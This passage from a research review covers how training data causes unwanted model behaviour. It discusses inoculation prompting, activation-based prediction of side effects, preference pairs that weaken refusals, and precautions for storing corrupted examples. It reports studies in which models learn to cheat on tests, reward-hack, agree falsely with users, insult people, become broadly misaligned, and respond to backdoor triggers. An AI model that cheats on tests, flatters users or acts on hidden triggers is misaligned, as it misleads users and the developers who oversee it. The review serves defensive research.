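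These datasets come from a deliberate search, so their number doesn't show how often ordinary data accidentally makes a model behave badly. The behaviours were often rare even after training, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained again on the same data. The study covers only models trained to imitate small, artificial datasets, and only single replies. Within those limits, it is good evidence that a careful reader can approve a dataset that makes a model worse.

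### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Sometimes a developer wants to keep training on flawed answers because they also teach something useful. Inoculation prompting tries to separate the two by changing the prompts. Two groups published the idea in October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. For programming answers that cheat on a test, it works as follows:

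1. Keep each answer as it is, including the cheating.
2. Add a request for the cheating to the training prompt, for example by asking for code that passes the one visible test and gets everything else wrong.
3. Fine-tune the model on the altered prompts and the unchanged answers.
4. Remove the request when people use the model. The developer can also add an instruction to write a general solution.

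Wichers and colleagues tried this on four kinds of flawed data, averaging over at least five training runs in most cases:

| Model and task | Bad habit in the training answers | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, programming | Returning the answer to the visible test | Two of four requests made the model better than before training, though every example cheated |
| Llama 3 8B, rating restaurant reviews | High scores only for reviews that mention ambiance | The best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
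| Gemma 2B, greatest common divisors | Always telling users that they are right | Most requests that treated the user as correct reduced false agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen2-7B, replies to Reddit posts | Insults | Four of five requests reduced harassment |

Giving a safety instruction only after training generally worked less well, and unrelated requests, such as avoiding a particular programming language, had little effect. Small changes in wording also mattered. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

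Tan and colleagues first trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, using the system message "You always speak in Spanish". The trained model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. They then used the system message "You are a malicious, evil assistant" when training on insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. This message greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, but the models kept the narrow habit they had learned. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Removing that habit requires a system message that names it.

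#### Why it might work

Both groups suggest that the request leaves training with less to change, because a model that already cheats when asked needs only a small update to match a cheating answer. In line with this, requests that made the model misbehave more before training also tended to protect it better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four of Wichers and colleagues' settings. A fifth setting gave no useful result because its model, Qwen2-7B, had not been trained to follow instructions and did not cheat when asked. Some of the requests still protected it.

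One of three other explanations in the online discussion *Inoculation prompting* is that asking the model to cheat turns cheating into obedience, so the model does not learn to ignore its user. If so, training on clean answers with the same request should do harm, because the model would learn to disobey it. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the tasks themselves, but the model trained this way on clean Reddit replies got worse at following instructions.

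One of the researchers therefore prefers the explanation that the request makes the model behave worse than the training answers do, so training on those answers no longer strengthens a cheating character. A commenter suggested instead that the model learns the bad behaviour only for prompts that contain the request. The simple version of this can't be right, because irrelevant requests barely help. Tan and colleagues also found that a system message gave no protection when it closely resembled a working one but left out the coding errors. But what the model learns does seem to be partly tied to the request, because the bad behaviour can return when the request does.

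#### Where the protection fails

Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt can trigger misalignment, and so can harmless system messages with a similar form or even the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that include reasoning, reduced this but did not eliminate it. The reward-hacking result in *Homeopathic Learning* is an example of the same problem. Given a system message that resembled the inoculation prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in RL for its production models, so the weakness matters outside small experiments.

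Mixed datasets also cause problems. If the request appears only on the bad examples, it marks them and may become a trigger. If it appears on every example, it doesn't match the good ones. Tan and colleagues trained on insecure code behind a trigger, mixed with an equal amount of secure code. They found that calling the assistant evil gave little protection, but a message saying that it was evil only when an unusual token appeared worked well. Wichers and colleagues put a request to cheat on all of their data, half of which was honest, and the model still improved. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

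Inoculation also requires the developer to know what the bad behaviour is. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they checked more willing to misbehave when asked. Their early results suggest that longer training may weaken the protection.

### Predicting side effects before training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a way to detect unknown side effects of training data without training on it. A program records the model's internal state at the last token of each training example and averages these states. It then adds a multiple of the average to the model's internal states while the model answers test questions. If the answers shift towards some behaviour, training on the data may cause the same shift.

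They tested this on data that looked unrelated to its effect, such as text that made the model favour pandas. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite:

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

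The method got the direction right in three cases, badly underestimated the effect for Reagan, and was wrong about New York City. Neither searching for keywords nor asking GPT-4o to read the data detected anything. On insecure code, the method predicted that unsafe answers would rise from 40.75% to 44.85%, close to the actual 45.40%. But secure code raised the rate even more, to 47.85%, so this experiment did not reproduce the contrast that defines emergent misalignment.

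A bigger weakness is that it is unclear how a developer would know which multiple to choose before training. Wang and colleagues report the best result over a range from 0 to 8. The time saved is also modest for small datasets. The panda prediction took about 7 minutes on one graphics processor, and the training took 42. A trial run is slower but shows how the data actually affect that model.

### The same text as the rejected answer

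A preference pair uses bad text in the opposite way, for instance with insecure code as the rejected answer and secure code as the chosen one. Training a model to reject malicious code might improve its behaviour in general, which would be the reverse of emergent misalignment, but there seems to be no published test of this.

The closest evidence is mixed. RECAP rewarded recovery from unsafe reasoning, which made replies to disguised harmful requests safer, but it uses RL instead of rejected answers. Preference data can also do harm. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues list harmful requests that a model refused twice before DPO and complied with afterwards. Ye and colleagues count 21 earlier datasets of preference pairs with surprising effects, including an evil persona. The datasets' creators had selected ordinary pairs that each leaned slightly towards the unwanted trait.

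A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on pairs of secure and insecure code, train another by SFT on the secure code alone, and then ask both about unrelated subjects. The questions would need to be difficult, because models already give few misaligned answers to the usual ones before this training, which leaves hardly any room to improve.

### Precautions

For anyone who stores corrupted examples or trains on them, these results suggest some inexpensive habits:

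- Store the corrupted text in a field that SFT programs don't read as the answer, and record what is wrong with it. A program that takes both halves of every pair as good answers would train the model to imitate the errors.
- Leave corrupted text in a prompt or prefill out of the loss, unless the purpose is to study imitation.
- Keep the label out of the text that the model sees. Use the same names, templates and formatting for clean and corrupted examples, so that nothing but the error separates them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks but have not tested whether it prevents backdoors.
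- Make a trial run on the full mixture, because the corrupted part may look harmless by itself. Include the good data that will accompany it in the real run.
- Ask the trained and untrained models the same unrelated questions, first plainly and then with cues from the training data, such as its subject, its format or a typical system message. After inoculation, also try the inoculation prompt, a paraphrase and its opposite.
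- With preference pairs, check that the chosen answers have not become less likely, and test refusals even if the pairs have nothing to do with safety.
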